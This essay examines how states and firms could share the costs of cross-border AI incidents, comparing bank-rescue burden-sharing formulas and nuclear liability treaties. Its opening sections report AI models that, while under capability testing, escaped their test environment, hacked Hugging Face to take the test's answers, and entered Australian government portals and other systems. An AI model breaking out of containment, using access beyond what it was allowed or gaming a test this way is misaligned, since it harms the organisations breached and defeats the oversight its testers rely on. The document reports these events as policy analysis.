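# Who Pays for Cross-Border AI Incidents: Dividing Losses Between States and Firms Under Rules Agreed in Advance

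## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm in another country

A cross-border AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes loss in at least one country other than the one where a company developed or operated it. Victims may bear the loss themselves, or it may fall on the company that built the system, that company's insurers, its industry, or taxpayers in one or more countries. No treaty sets out how to divide these losses. Victims rely on each country's ordinary accident law, and governments rely on general rules of international law, under which a state must pay only if it has itself broken a duty.

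Governments have written special rules for some other activities whose accidents cross borders, such as nuclear power, space launches and the shipping of oil, and they have looked for ways to share the cost of rescuing international banks. Since 2025 lawyers and policy researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI, but they disagree about who should pay first. They also disagree about whether the parties should fix their shares by formula before anything happens, or agree only on the factors that matter and work out the shares once the facts are in. In international law, the state of origin is the one from whose territory or jurisdiction someone carried out the harmful activity, and an affected state is one where the loss falls.

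### The intrusions of June and July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website AI developers use to store and share models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Rachel Metz's Bloomberg article *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* quotes the company's description of the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The public did not know whose system it was until 21 July, when OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, announced that the models were its own. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down, when they got out of the test environment and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database.

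The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other online services, which it did not name. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The remedies OpenAI listed in July included help with the forensic work and access to OpenAI's restricted cyber programme for Hugging Face's security team, but no payment. By the end of September, Hugging Face had indicated that it would not go to court, and Nvidia had agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

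Both companies are American, although Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. The most famous AI accident of the year was therefore, on paper, a case of one American company harming another, though the victim had users around the world.

The clearer cross-border case came to light only because OpenAI went back through its older tests. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model working on a research question about medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. They told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September,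 83 days after the intrusion, by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI's public statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) sets out agency by agency, covers three more bodies: a crime-statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department, and a national health-statistics institute, where the agents tried and failed to get past access controls. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) added the fire-history service of the New South Wales parks agency. OpenAI found no sign that its models had taken anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that other developers'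 models also broke into systems. Anthropic discovered that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing, and Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing logins.

OpenAI apologised to Australians in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and promised support for the country's cyber defences. Its recorded spending, however, went to reviewing what its agents had done. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that this review was costing the company over US$500,000 a day by early October. That rate comes to about $15 million a month. Australian taxpayers paid for a taskforce, a review by several agencies and the repair of the portal, so each side carried its own costs.

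Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese, the Australian prime minister, describing the direct consequences as minor, and the public information supports him. The breach was therefore a mild test of the law. The legal gap that cost little when a model copied some health statistics would cost a great deal if a model stopped a hospital's systems or a payments network.

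### Suing a developer in another country

Suppose the model had wiped the records of a private clinic in Melbourne, and the clinic wanted OpenAI to pay. The clinic would need a law to sue under, proof that OpenAI was at fault, proof that the model caused the loss, and a way to collect the money. It could fail at any of these points.

Many courts apply the law of the place of harm. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where it was caused, and Australia's High Court adopted the law of the place of the wrong for foreign accidents in 2002. American states vary. California judges, for example, weigh each state's interest in having its own law applied. A place-of-harm rule works well enough when the harm occurs at a single clinic, but it works badly when a password is stolen, because the server may be in one country,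 the account holder may live in another, and the employer whose files the password opens may do business in a third.

Fault is the harder obstacle, because most accident law makes the victim show that the defendant was careless. The exception is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even without carelessness, which legislatures and courts keep for particular cases such as defective products or unusually dangerous activities. The Next Web offers two readings of the Hugging Face breach. On the first, a machine escaped by itself and the whole industry has a new problem. On the second, an engineer misconfigured the test environment, and OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". In court, OpenAI would probably have to pay on the second reading but not the first, because negligence law covers a badly configured test environment, while a developer that took every reasonable precaution against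 an unforeseeable escape has a defence. Only strict liability would entitle the victim to compensation on both readings.

Laws against hacking fill little of the gap, because they generally require a person who intended to gain access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised this difficulty in the title of a note published two days after OpenAI's admission, *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face: Harm Without Malicious Intent* (2026). In Australia, federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but that may be too confident. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges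 because no law covered the agent's actions. His government now plans to consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

American proceedings have not produced money for victims either. In late September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If a court accepted that argument, every later claimant's case would be much easier to make. But the group does not believe that it was hacked itself, and it is seeking an order to stop unauthorised access, so nobody would be compensated even if it won. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether the company broke that state's consumer-protection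 laws, but that inquiry concerns Alabama's own citizens (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Then the clinic must prove causation, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Services Australia learned of its own breach from OpenAI. OpenAI's security team wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later, according to IT-Online, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This need not mean bad faith, since such reviews turn up more as they go on, but a claimant who had relied on the email would have pleaded the wrong case.

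Finally, the clinic has to collect the money. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney, so it may have assets within reach of an Australian court. A smaller developer probably would not, so the clinic would have to take its judgment to California, where a state statute lets courts recognise foreign money judgments as long as the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant. The statute excludes fines and penalties, so the "significant penalties" that Australia's planned AI regulator could impose would affect only companies with something to lose in Australia.

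The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a treaty on enforcing judgments abroad. Even if it ratified, the treaty's rule for accidents would not help much, because it covers only death, bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and requires the defendant's act to have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a model running in California corrupted files in Melbourne, an Australian judgment would not qualify under this rule, because the files are not tangible property and the act took place in California. The developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could order, and insurers currently offer little cover for AI losses.

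### Europe's product rules, and the directive it dropped

The European Union will soon make some of these steps easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

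The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that one is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative instead of suing in California. Courts have yet to work out how well this fits a model delivered over the internet, with no importer in the ordinary sense.

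The directive would have done almost nothing for the victims of 2026, even if it had been in force. Only individuals can claim, which rules out both Hugging Face and Services Australia. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not the copying of a password. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

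In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant proved a breach of duty, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Member states and industry gave the proposal little support, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw it, which it did later that year. A European company that loses money because of a foreign AI system, without any injury or property damage, therefore depends on whichever member state's law applies, and the rules can differ among the 27 states.

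### What one government owes another

Whether Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States government instead depends on the general rules in the Articles on Responsibility of States. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001, and courts treat them largely as a statement of existing law. A state owes reparation for an internationally wrongful act, which is conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct is ordinarily not attributable to its government. The closest exception covers a company acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and a test that OpenAI ran for its own purposes does not appear to fit it.

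The remaining basis for holding a state liable is its own failure to act. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The court cited every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The resulting standard, called due diligence, requires a state to make reasonable efforts, so a government that regulates sensibly owes nothing, however large the loss in another country.

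Applying this duty to the Medicare breach raises two difficulties. First, it would be hard to show that the American government knew of the June intrusion in time to stop it, because OpenAI's own security team recorded it only in August. A claimant could argue that the government should have required better containment of such tests after the July breach, but that argument helps only the victims of later incidents. Second, states disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it does. Britain and New Zealand have said that they do not yet see a binding rule specific to cyberspace, and the text that states agreed at the United Nations in 2015 is a voluntary norm.

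A state that got past these obstacles could claim full reparation, which may mean restoring things as they were, paying compensation or apologising. The amount drops if the injured state's own negligence contributed to the harm, as it might if one of its agencies left a portal open to attack. When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the Articles let the injured state claim against each of them, up to the total of its loss. They leave open any claims the paying state may have against the others, but contain no rule for dividing the loss among them.

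### Three questions about one loss

Arguments about AI losses often mix three separate questions. The first is what the firm owes its victims, which accident law and the European directives address. The second is how firms split the cost among themselves. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in another company's software, so OpenAI might ask that vendor to contribute. An industry might also agree to cover part of the cost of any one member's accident. The third is how states share any loss that remains after the firms have paid what they can or must.

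In a hypothetical case, an AI system causes $2 billion in losses across six countries. The developer can pay $600 million before it goes bankrupt, and other firms in an industry pool add $400 million. The states can divide the remaining $1 billion among themselves or leave it with the victims. Holding the developer liable does not settle who bears that remainder. If the states split it by GDP, the developer can still be held liable, because the states can take over the victims' claims against it.

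### Formula, criteria or bargaining

An apartment building can illustrate the three ways to settle shares. Three neighbours own flats of 120, 80 and 40 square metres. A shared pipe bursts, and the repair costs €12,000.

If the neighbours have a **fixed formula**, they agreed before any accident on a rule that turns measured quantities into each party's share. Theirs uses floor area, so they owe €6,000, €4,000 and €2,000. The quantity that determines the shares is called the contribution key. It can also be a weighted mix of several quantities, and between states it might be GDP or installed computing capacity. Anyone can check the neighbours' shares by measuring the flats, but the formula ignores the fact that the owner of the smallest flat had disregarded a plumber's warning.

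Under **agreed criteria**, the house rules name an arbitrator and list the factors the arbitrator will weigh after the event, such as fault, benefit from the pipe and capacity to pay. The arbitrator might charge the careless owner €7,000 and the others €3,000 and €2,000, but a different arbitrator might charge her €5,000. The neighbours therefore know in advance which factors will count, but not how much each of them will owe.

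**Ad hoc bargaining** means negotiating who pays after the damage has started, because nothing was agreed in advance. It is like the owners of flats in one building negotiating over a leak while the water is still running. The owner on the top floor is dry and can wait, but the owner on the ground floor has water coming through her ceiling and may offer far more than her fair share just to get a plumber in.

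Australia had no rule to invoke in September 2026, so Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in person with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Albanese received an apology and an offer of help.

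## The case for a fixed formula: the argument from bank rescues

The strongest argument for fixing the shares in advance comes from economists who study bank failures. By the early 2000s, banks such as Nordea and Fortis did much of their business outside their home countries, but any public rescue money still came from national budgets. If one of them failed, several governments would have a few days to agree whether to save it and who should pay.

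Goodhart and Schoenmaker (2006), in *Burden sharing in a banking crisis in Europe*, doubted that governments could manage this. Charles Goodhart was a professor at the London School of Economics, and Dirk Schoenmaker was a deputy director at the Dutch finance ministry. By a rescue they mean a recapitalisation, in which governments put new capital into a failing bank so that it can keep lending, but dismiss its managers and wipe out its shareholders. They take no view on whether such rescues are desirable, and assume only that governments will want one when the benefit of preventing a wider crisis exceeds the cost. They cite a survey of 40 banking crises in which governments spent an average of 13% of national GDP on cleaning up.

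Governments tend to save the domestic part of an international bank. Italy's 1982 rescue of Banco Ambrosiano covered the bank's Italian business but at first left out its Luxembourg subsidiary. *Resolution of international banks* (Schoenmaker, 2017) points out that in 2008 the US Federal Reserve gave bridge financing only to the American part of Lehman Brothers.

### How a worthwhile rescue falls through

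The formal argument goes back to a model the economist Xavier Freixas published in 2003. Suppose rescuing a bank costs €10 billion and three countries would gain from it. North, where the bank has its headquarters, would gain €6 billion, East €5 billion and South €4 billion. Their combined gain of €15 billion exceeds the cost, so the rescue should go ahead. But no country would gain as much as €10 billion, so none will pay for it alone.

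The three governments therefore have to bargain, and each has a reason to offer little. A rescued bank benefits East whether East paid a lot or nothing, so East is tempted to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit without contributing. Each government also knows its own stake better than its neighbours do, so the easiest way to pay less is to understate it. If North alone claims a stake of 3 instead of 6, and the countries split the cost in proportion to their claims, North pays 2.5 instead of 4 and the rescue still happens. If North and East both halve their claims, the declared benefits add up to only 9.5, which is less than the rescue costs. The governments then let the bank fail, although all three would have been better off saving it.

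Goodhart and Schoenmaker expect the home country to end up deciding alone whether to pay the whole bill or let the bank close. In this example, North lets it close.

In *Can European Bank Bailouts Work?*, Schoenmaker and Siegmann (2012) later modelled this bargaining as a game in which each country names a contribution and the rescue goes ahead if the contributions cover the cost. They acknowledge that the game has more than one stable outcome. If East and South have already offered 6 between them, North does best by adding the missing 4, because it then gains 6. But if the others offer nothing, North does best by offering nothing too. In both cases, no country can do better by changing only its own offer.

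So the model proves only that bargaining can fail. The economists expect it to fail because bank rescues are rare and expensive. Countries that deal with each other every month can punish a neighbour who shirks, but a government in a once-in-a-generation crisis has little to fear from the next round. A sceptic could answer that European governments bargain with each other every week, so one that shirked on a bank rescue would suffer for it in other negotiations. The experience of 2008 supports the economists, though it doesn't settle the matter. On VoxEU in 2012, Goodhart cited the Fortis and Dexia rescues as evidence that such talks between states are "rarely productive, or amicable".

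### Which shares every country will accept

If the three countries have agreed on a formula beforehand, none of them gains by understating its stake once the bank is in trouble. But they still have to choose a formula that each is willing to sign. The table compares a formula based on each country's gains with one based on the size of its economy, assuming North has 70% of the combined GDP, East 20% and South 10%.

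| Country | Gain from the rescue | Payment if shares follow gains | Payment if shares follow size |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| East | 5 | 3.33 | 2 |
| South | 4 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 10 |

When shares are based on gains, each of the three countries pays two-thirds of what it receives, so all are better off. When shares are based on size, North has to pay 7 for something worth 6 to it, so it refuses. East and South would have benefited from this formula, but they cannot cover the missing 7 without renegotiating.

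A country joins a rescue only if its benefit is at least as large as its share of the cost. If B is the total benefit, C the total cost, a the country's fraction of the benefit and k its fraction of the cost, it joins when a × B ≥ k × C. If the formula sets each country's k equal to its a, the two cancel and the condition becomes B ≥ C, so every country joins exactly when the rescue's total benefit is at least its total cost.

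The same condition determines how accurate a formula needs to be. In the example the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, so each country will accept a share of the cost up to 1.5 times its share of the benefit. North receives 40% of the benefit and will accept up to 60% of the cost. Even an equal three-way split would work here, at 3.33 each. The formula can be crude when a rescue is worth many times what it costs, but it must follow the benefits closely when the rescue is barely worthwhile.

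### A general fund, or shares that follow the bank

Goodhart and Schoenmaker worked out two schemes in detail. In their **general fund**, every participating country would pay a fixed share, whether or not the failing bank does business there. The European Central Bank would borrow the money, and countries would service the debt out of seigniorage, the income that central banks earn from issuing currency. The shares would follow the European Central Bank's capital key, which averages a country's share of total GDP and its share of total population.

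They illustrate the cost with a typical large bank that has lost its entire capital of €20 billion and another €10 billion, so restoring its capital takes €30 billion. With interest at 5% and half the money written off over four years, the countries together would pay €5.25 billion a year, including €1.11 billion from Germany and €0.78 billion from France.

Euro-area governments have since used this kind of formula, although for lending to states. In 2010 they set up a facility to lend up to €440 billion to members in difficulty, and they guaranteed its borrowing according to the central bank key (Schoenmaker 2010, *Burden sharing*). The European Stability Mechanism, a treaty-based fund, uses the same key. As of 2017, it could put money directly into a bank only if its members voted unanimously, and only after the bank's creditors and home country had contributed. Countries that share the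 cost can also afford larger rescues. Schoenmaker estimates that in 2015 recapitalising the three largest Dutch banks would have cost 12.3% of Dutch GDP, while recapitalising the three largest euro-area banks would have cost 2.3% of euro-area GDP.

In their scheme for **sharing by location**, only the countries where the bank operates pay, in proportion to the assets it holds in each. They chose assets because these give a rough measure of the harm a rescue is meant to prevent. Loans are assets, so a bank's assets in a country roughly measure how much credit that country would lose if the bank closed. The bank's size there also gives some idea of how badly its failure would hurt other banks in the country.

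Deutsche Bank is their main example. It had €18.7 billion of capital in 2004, and on the same assumptions a rescue would take €28.1 billion. The bank held 25% of its assets in Germany, about 21% in the United Kingdom and about 20% in other European countries. The formula counts only European assets, so Germany would pay 25/66 of the total, or €10.6 billion. The UK would pay €8.9 billion and the other EU countries €8.5 billion (the shares add up to €0.1 billion less than the total because of rounding).

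Under the central bank key, Germany would pay about €5.9 billion of the same bill and the UK about €4.0 billion. The remaining €18.1 billion or so would fall on the other EU countries, including any where Deutsche Bank did no business. Those countries might gain almost nothing from the rescue, in which case they would fail the joining condition at any positive share. For this reason, Goodhart and Schoenmaker (2009) conclude in *Fiscal Burden Sharing in Cross-Border Banking Crises* that sharing by location is better at preventing the breakdown that Freixas described.

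The location scheme works poorly for a bank like HSBC, which had 32% of its assets in the UK, 11% in the rest of Europe and 57% elsewhere. In a European scheme the UK would pay €54.8 billion of a €74.1 billion rescue, or 74% of the cost. If benefits are proportional to assets, the UK would get about 32% of the benefit, so it should agree only if the rescue is worth at least €171 billion to the world, or 2.3 times its cost. The Asian and American countries where HSBC does most of its business would pay nothing.

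### Thirty banks in a simulation

Schoenmaker and Siegmann simulated rescues of the 30 European banks with the most capital in 2010 to test how much difference an advance agreement would make. Each bank suffered a loss that made it insolvent, and rescuing it cost as much as its original capital. They varied the benefit of the rescue from low to high and divided it among countries according to where the bank held its assets. They then added a random error to each country's figure, because the political mood affects how governments value a rescue. They made 500 random draws for each bank at each level of benefit.

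They compared five ways of deciding whether to rescue a bank. In one, a single European authority weighs the benefits to Europe as a whole. In three others, countries share the cost according to where the bank's assets are and vote in proportion to their cost shares, with a rescue requiring a simple majority, a 74% majority or unanimity. In the last, the home country decides and pays alone, which is the outcome the researchers expect from bargaining. The table shows the average benefit per euro of cost at which the bank is rescued under each method. The ideal figure is 1.

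| Who decides | All 30 banks | Mostly domestic banks | Banks spread across Europe | Banks spread across the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European authority | 1.47 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 2.69 |
| Vote, simple majority | 1.67 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 3.28 |
| Vote, 74% majority | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 3.33 |
| Vote, unanimity | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 3.51 |
| Home country alone | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.88 | 4.25 |

On average, a rescue has to be worth 2.33 times its cost before a home country will pay for it alone. Under a cost-sharing agreement with a majority vote, 1.67 times is enough. Even the European authority turns down some rescues that are worth more than they cost, because Europe bears the whole cost and some of the benefit goes to other continents.

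A formula helps most with banks that operate across Europe. Nordea had only 23% of its assets in Sweden, its home country. Sweden alone would rescue it only if the benefit were at least 4.49 times the cost, but the countries involved, voting unanimously, would rescue it at 1.27 times. A formula adds little for a mainly domestic bank, since the home country already receives most of the benefit.

The voting threshold mattered much less than having an agreement. Most banks had large operations in only two or three European countries, so the same countries usually decided the vote whether it took 50% or 74%. The exception was ABN Amro, which still had small holdings in many countries after its break-up in 2007 and 2008. Any one of those countries could block a unanimous decision, and the Netherlands alone would have rescued the bank slightly more readily (at 1.18) than the group acting unanimously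 (at 1.24).

Two assumptions in the simulation favor the formula. Schoenmaker and Siegmann set cost shares by asset location and assume that benefits also follow asset location, so the shares match the benefits on average by construction. They also assume that bargaining ends with the home country acting alone. If governments sometimes bargained successfully, the gap between the bottom row and the others would shrink.

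### Supervisors who share the bill

The simulation also leaves out moral hazard, the objection that critics of burden sharing raise most often. Moral hazard means taking less care because others will bear part of the loss. Bank shareholders and managers may do this, though they gain little from a rescue that wipes out the shareholders and dismisses the managers. The concern is harder to dismiss for national supervisors. If Germany pays only 21% of the cost of rescuing a German bank, German supervisors have less reason to spend effort and political capital on keeping it safe.

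Goodhart and Schoenmaker accept this criticism of the general fund, but they reply that under their location scheme, a finance ministry that knows it will pay for a bank's local business will press its supervisors to do their job. Schoenmaker adds that governments can be open about how they would share the cost while staying vague about whether they would rescue a given bank, so no bank can count on being saved. *A macro approach to international bank resolution* (Schoenmaker, 2017) also cites two other economists, who argue that refusing to plan for rescues creates moral hazard too, because everyone expects a government to give in during a severe crisis, as the American government did in 2008.

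These replies do not fully solve the problem. *A Crisis-Bailout Game* (Salcedo, Sultanum and Zhou, 2015) models two parties who both suffer from a crisis. Only one of them can make the crisis less likely, and its effort is costly and hidden from the other. If the two deal with each other only once and prevention costs that party too much relative to its own expected loss, nothing will induce it to make the effort.

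The three-country example shows how a formula can make this worse. Suppose that North supervises the bank, and that spending 1 on better supervision would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. With no agreement, a failing bank gets no rescue and North loses 6. Better supervision then saves North 20% of 6, or 1.2, so North pays for it. Now suppose the countries agree to share rescue costs in proportion to their gains, so that a failure costs North only 4. Supervision then saves North only 0.8, so North stops paying for it. The formula therefore raises the expected cost to the three countries together from 2.5 (a 10% chance of losing 15, plus the 1 spent on supervision) to 3 (a 30% chance of paying 10).

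They can fix this by charging North more than its share of the gain. If North pays 55% of any rescue, East 25% and South 20%, a failure costs North 5.5 and supervision saves it 1.1, so it keeps supervising. The expected total falls to 2. All three countries still accept, because each pays less than it gains. In this example, any share between 50% and 60% would keep North both supervising and willing to accept. The range exists only because the rescue is worth well over its cost. If the benefit were 11 instead of 15, divided in the same proportions, North would accept no more than 44%, which is too little to keep it supervising.

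Eight Nordic and Baltic countries put a similar idea into a formula. Their finance ministries, central banks and supervisors signed a *Cooperation agreement on cross-border financial stability, crisis management and resolution* (2010), with a cost-sharing model in an annex. Half of a country's share depends on how much of the bank's business is there, measured by risk-weighted assets, and half on how much responsibility the country has for supervising the bank. If a bank has 60% of its risk-weighted assets at home and 40% in branches in a neighbouring country, and the home supervisor has full power over those branches, the home country pays 80% (the average of 60% and 100%) and the neighbour pays 20%.

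The signatories could then adjust the result. A country would pay more if a larger share of the bank's bad assets were there, and less if its authorities had detected the trouble early and warned the others. The formula would give a starting figure, and the parties would argue about the corrections, which require the same kind of judgement as agreed criteria.

The agreement was not legally binding, and Goodhart and Schoenmaker had warned in 2006 that such memoranda would not be enough, because nobody can enforce them. The Nordic-Baltic Stability Group's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Coordination on cross-border financial stability* (2018) replaced the agreement and contains no cost-sharing formula. By then European law had created separate authorities to wind up failing banks, and the memorandum tells the group not to duplicate their work, which may explain the omission.

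### Gaming, transfers and free-riding

A government that expects to pay according to a bank's assets in its country may push a struggling bank to move assets abroad, or off its balance sheet, just before it fails. Goodhart and Schoenmaker would prevent this by using the last audited accounts from before the crisis. The Nordic and Baltic countries chose figures at least 12 months old. Older figures are less accurate, but a government cannot change them once it expects a failure.

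Transfers between countries are mainly a problem for the general fund. Countries with sound banks pay in and countries with weak banks draw out, so those with sound banks have good reason not to join. Location-based shares largely avoid this, because the countries that pay are the ones that benefit. But a small country where a foreign bank dominates the market can still go unprotected, because the bigger countries may vote to let the bank fail if it matters little in its home country. The paper suggests charging the small country more than its assets alone would require and giving it a larger vote to match.

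They have no full answer to free-riding. Countries that don't sign the agreement still benefit from financial stability, and those that would pay the most have the strongest reason to stay out. Their example is the United Kingdom, which had 24% of the EU's banking assets but only 14.4% of the central bank key, so sharing by location would have cost it far more than a general fund. They reply that Britain would benefit greatly from stability, but concede that it might not join. In 2012 Goodhart reported that there had been virtually no discussion of the location formula, and no progress.

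### Stopping an AI incident and paying its victims

Several countries can gain from a bank rescue at once because it prevents further losses. Some spending on a cross-border AI incident would also prevent further losses, such as money spent to find and shut down the servers a runaway agent is using, repair a flaw in widely used software, or restore a payments network. The Freixas argument applies almost unchanged to this spending on containment.

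Suppose the hypothetical AI system from the previous section, which causes $2 billion in losses across six countries and bankrupts its developer, is still spreading. Stopping it would cost another $300 million and spare each country $150 million in further losses. No country will spend $300 million on its own to save $150 million. If they have already agreed to equal shares, each pays $50 million and comes out $100 million ahead. Without an agreement, they have to negotiate while the losses grow, and each has the same reason to play down its stake that governments have when a bank is failing.

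The argument fails for compensation, which is paid to people who have already suffered the loss. If governments pay the victims of a past incident $1 billion, the victims gain $1 billion and taxpayers lose $1 billion, so B equals C and there is no surplus to share. A country will join only if its share of the bill is no larger than the sum its own victims would receive. Since the shares and the receipts both add up to $1 billion, the only formula every country would accept is one in which each pays for its own victims, which it could do without a treaty.

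Goodhart and Schoenmaker made the same distinction for banks. They listed two aims for a rescue, protecting the wider economy and stopping contagion, and left out helping depositors because deposit insurance already does that. This is one reason they based the cost shares on assets rather than deposits.

Countries might still agree to share compensation before an incident, while nobody knows whose citizens will be hurt. But this would be a form of insurance, which appeals only to countries that expect to receive roughly as much as they pay in. There are also fairness arguments, for example that the state of origin should pay because it allowed the activity. Neither the insurance argument nor the fairness arguments depend on the claim that bargaining destroys a benefit everyone could have had.

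Some payments both compensate a loss and help contain the harm. Governments that order farmers to slaughter infected cattle usually pay for the animals, partly because a farmer who expects a ruinous loss may hide the disease. Similarly, paying a company that takes its systems offline to stop a harmful agent from spreading would compensate the company and protect others. The case for setting such payments by formula is as strong as it is for other containment costs, up to the amount needed to get companies to act.

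Even for containment, the comparison with banks has limits. When a single company runs the harmful system, it can often simply switch it off. This costs little, and the company's own government has enough reason to insist on it, much as a home country will rescue a mostly domestic bank without help. A formula matters more when the harmful system runs on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, or when the repair is slow and expensive.

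AI also has no good equivalent of a bank's balance sheet. Deutsche Bank's accounts showed roughly which countries its failure would harm, but no one could have predicted from OpenAI's sales in Australia that one of its experimental models would get into a Medicare portal. A formula for AI containment would therefore have to use a cruder measure, such as GDP. That is tolerable if stopping an incident early is worth many times its cost, because countries will then accept shares that only loosely match their benefits.

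Requiring unanimity did little damage in the simulation because European bank rescues mostly involved two or three governments. A fast-spreading AI incident could involve fifty, many with small stakes, and would be more like the ABN Amro case. Goodhart and Schoenmaker suggest keeping countries with less than 5% of a bank's assets out of the crisis meeting, unless the bank is a large part of their banking system. An AI agreement could use a similar cut-off, or let a weighted majority commit every country to paying.

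## How nuclear treaties divide a bill by formula

Many European governments signed a treaty with a formula for nuclear accidents as early as 1963, though they never adopted the location formula for bank rescues. A reactor accident, like a cross-border AI incident, can do damage in several countries and cost more than the company responsible can pay. Two sets of treaties deal with this by dividing the loss into layers. Each layer is a band of loss that one source of money covers before the next has to pay.

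In Europe, the Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money to what nuclear operators owe under the Paris Convention of 1960. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which governments adopted through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1997, is open to states everywhere.

### One company and one court

Under both systems, the operator of the plant is strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The treaties also direct all claims to the operator, a rule called channelling, so victims need not work out who in the supply chain was responsible. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims claim against the power company, and the valve maker owes them nothing. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the courts of a single country, usually the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.

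Under rules like these, the Melbourne clinic in the first section would still have had to show that the model caused its loss, probably in a Californian court. But it would have known whom to sue and where, and that the defendant was insured. In return, many countries limit what an operator can owe. France, for example, limits it to €700 million for a nuclear plant, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

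### Three layers in Europe

The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004) sets the current European sums. The operator pays at least the first €700 million, through its insurer or other security. The state where the plant stands pays any remaining loss up to €1.2 billion. All the member states together pay for losses between €1.2 billion and €1.5 billion.

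Suppose an accident at a French reactor causes €1.4 billion of damage. The operator pays €700 million, the French government pays €500 million, and the treaty members, including France, share the last €200 million. If the damage were €5 billion, the treaties would guarantee only €1.5 billion, which the victims would have to share unless France chose to pay more.

The contribution key for the shared layer has two parts. GDP determines 35% of it, and the thermal power of a country's reactors, which is the heat that regulators license them to produce, determines the other 65%. If a state has a fraction g of the members' combined GDP and a fraction p of their reactor capacity, it pays:

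€300 million × (0.35 × g + 0.65 × p)

A state with 20% of the GDP and no reactors therefore pays 7%, or €21 million. A state with 40% of the GDP and 70% of the reactor capacity pays 59.5%, or €178.5 million.

The member states explained the formula in a commentary they adopted in 2010, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published as *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020). They regarded thermal power as a fair measure of the risk from all of a country's nuclear installations, and they gave it the larger weight because of the "polluter pays" principle. The 1963 version had weighted the two parts equally. The states also admitted that the formula was a compromise, and described the payments from countries without reactors as an act of solidarity.

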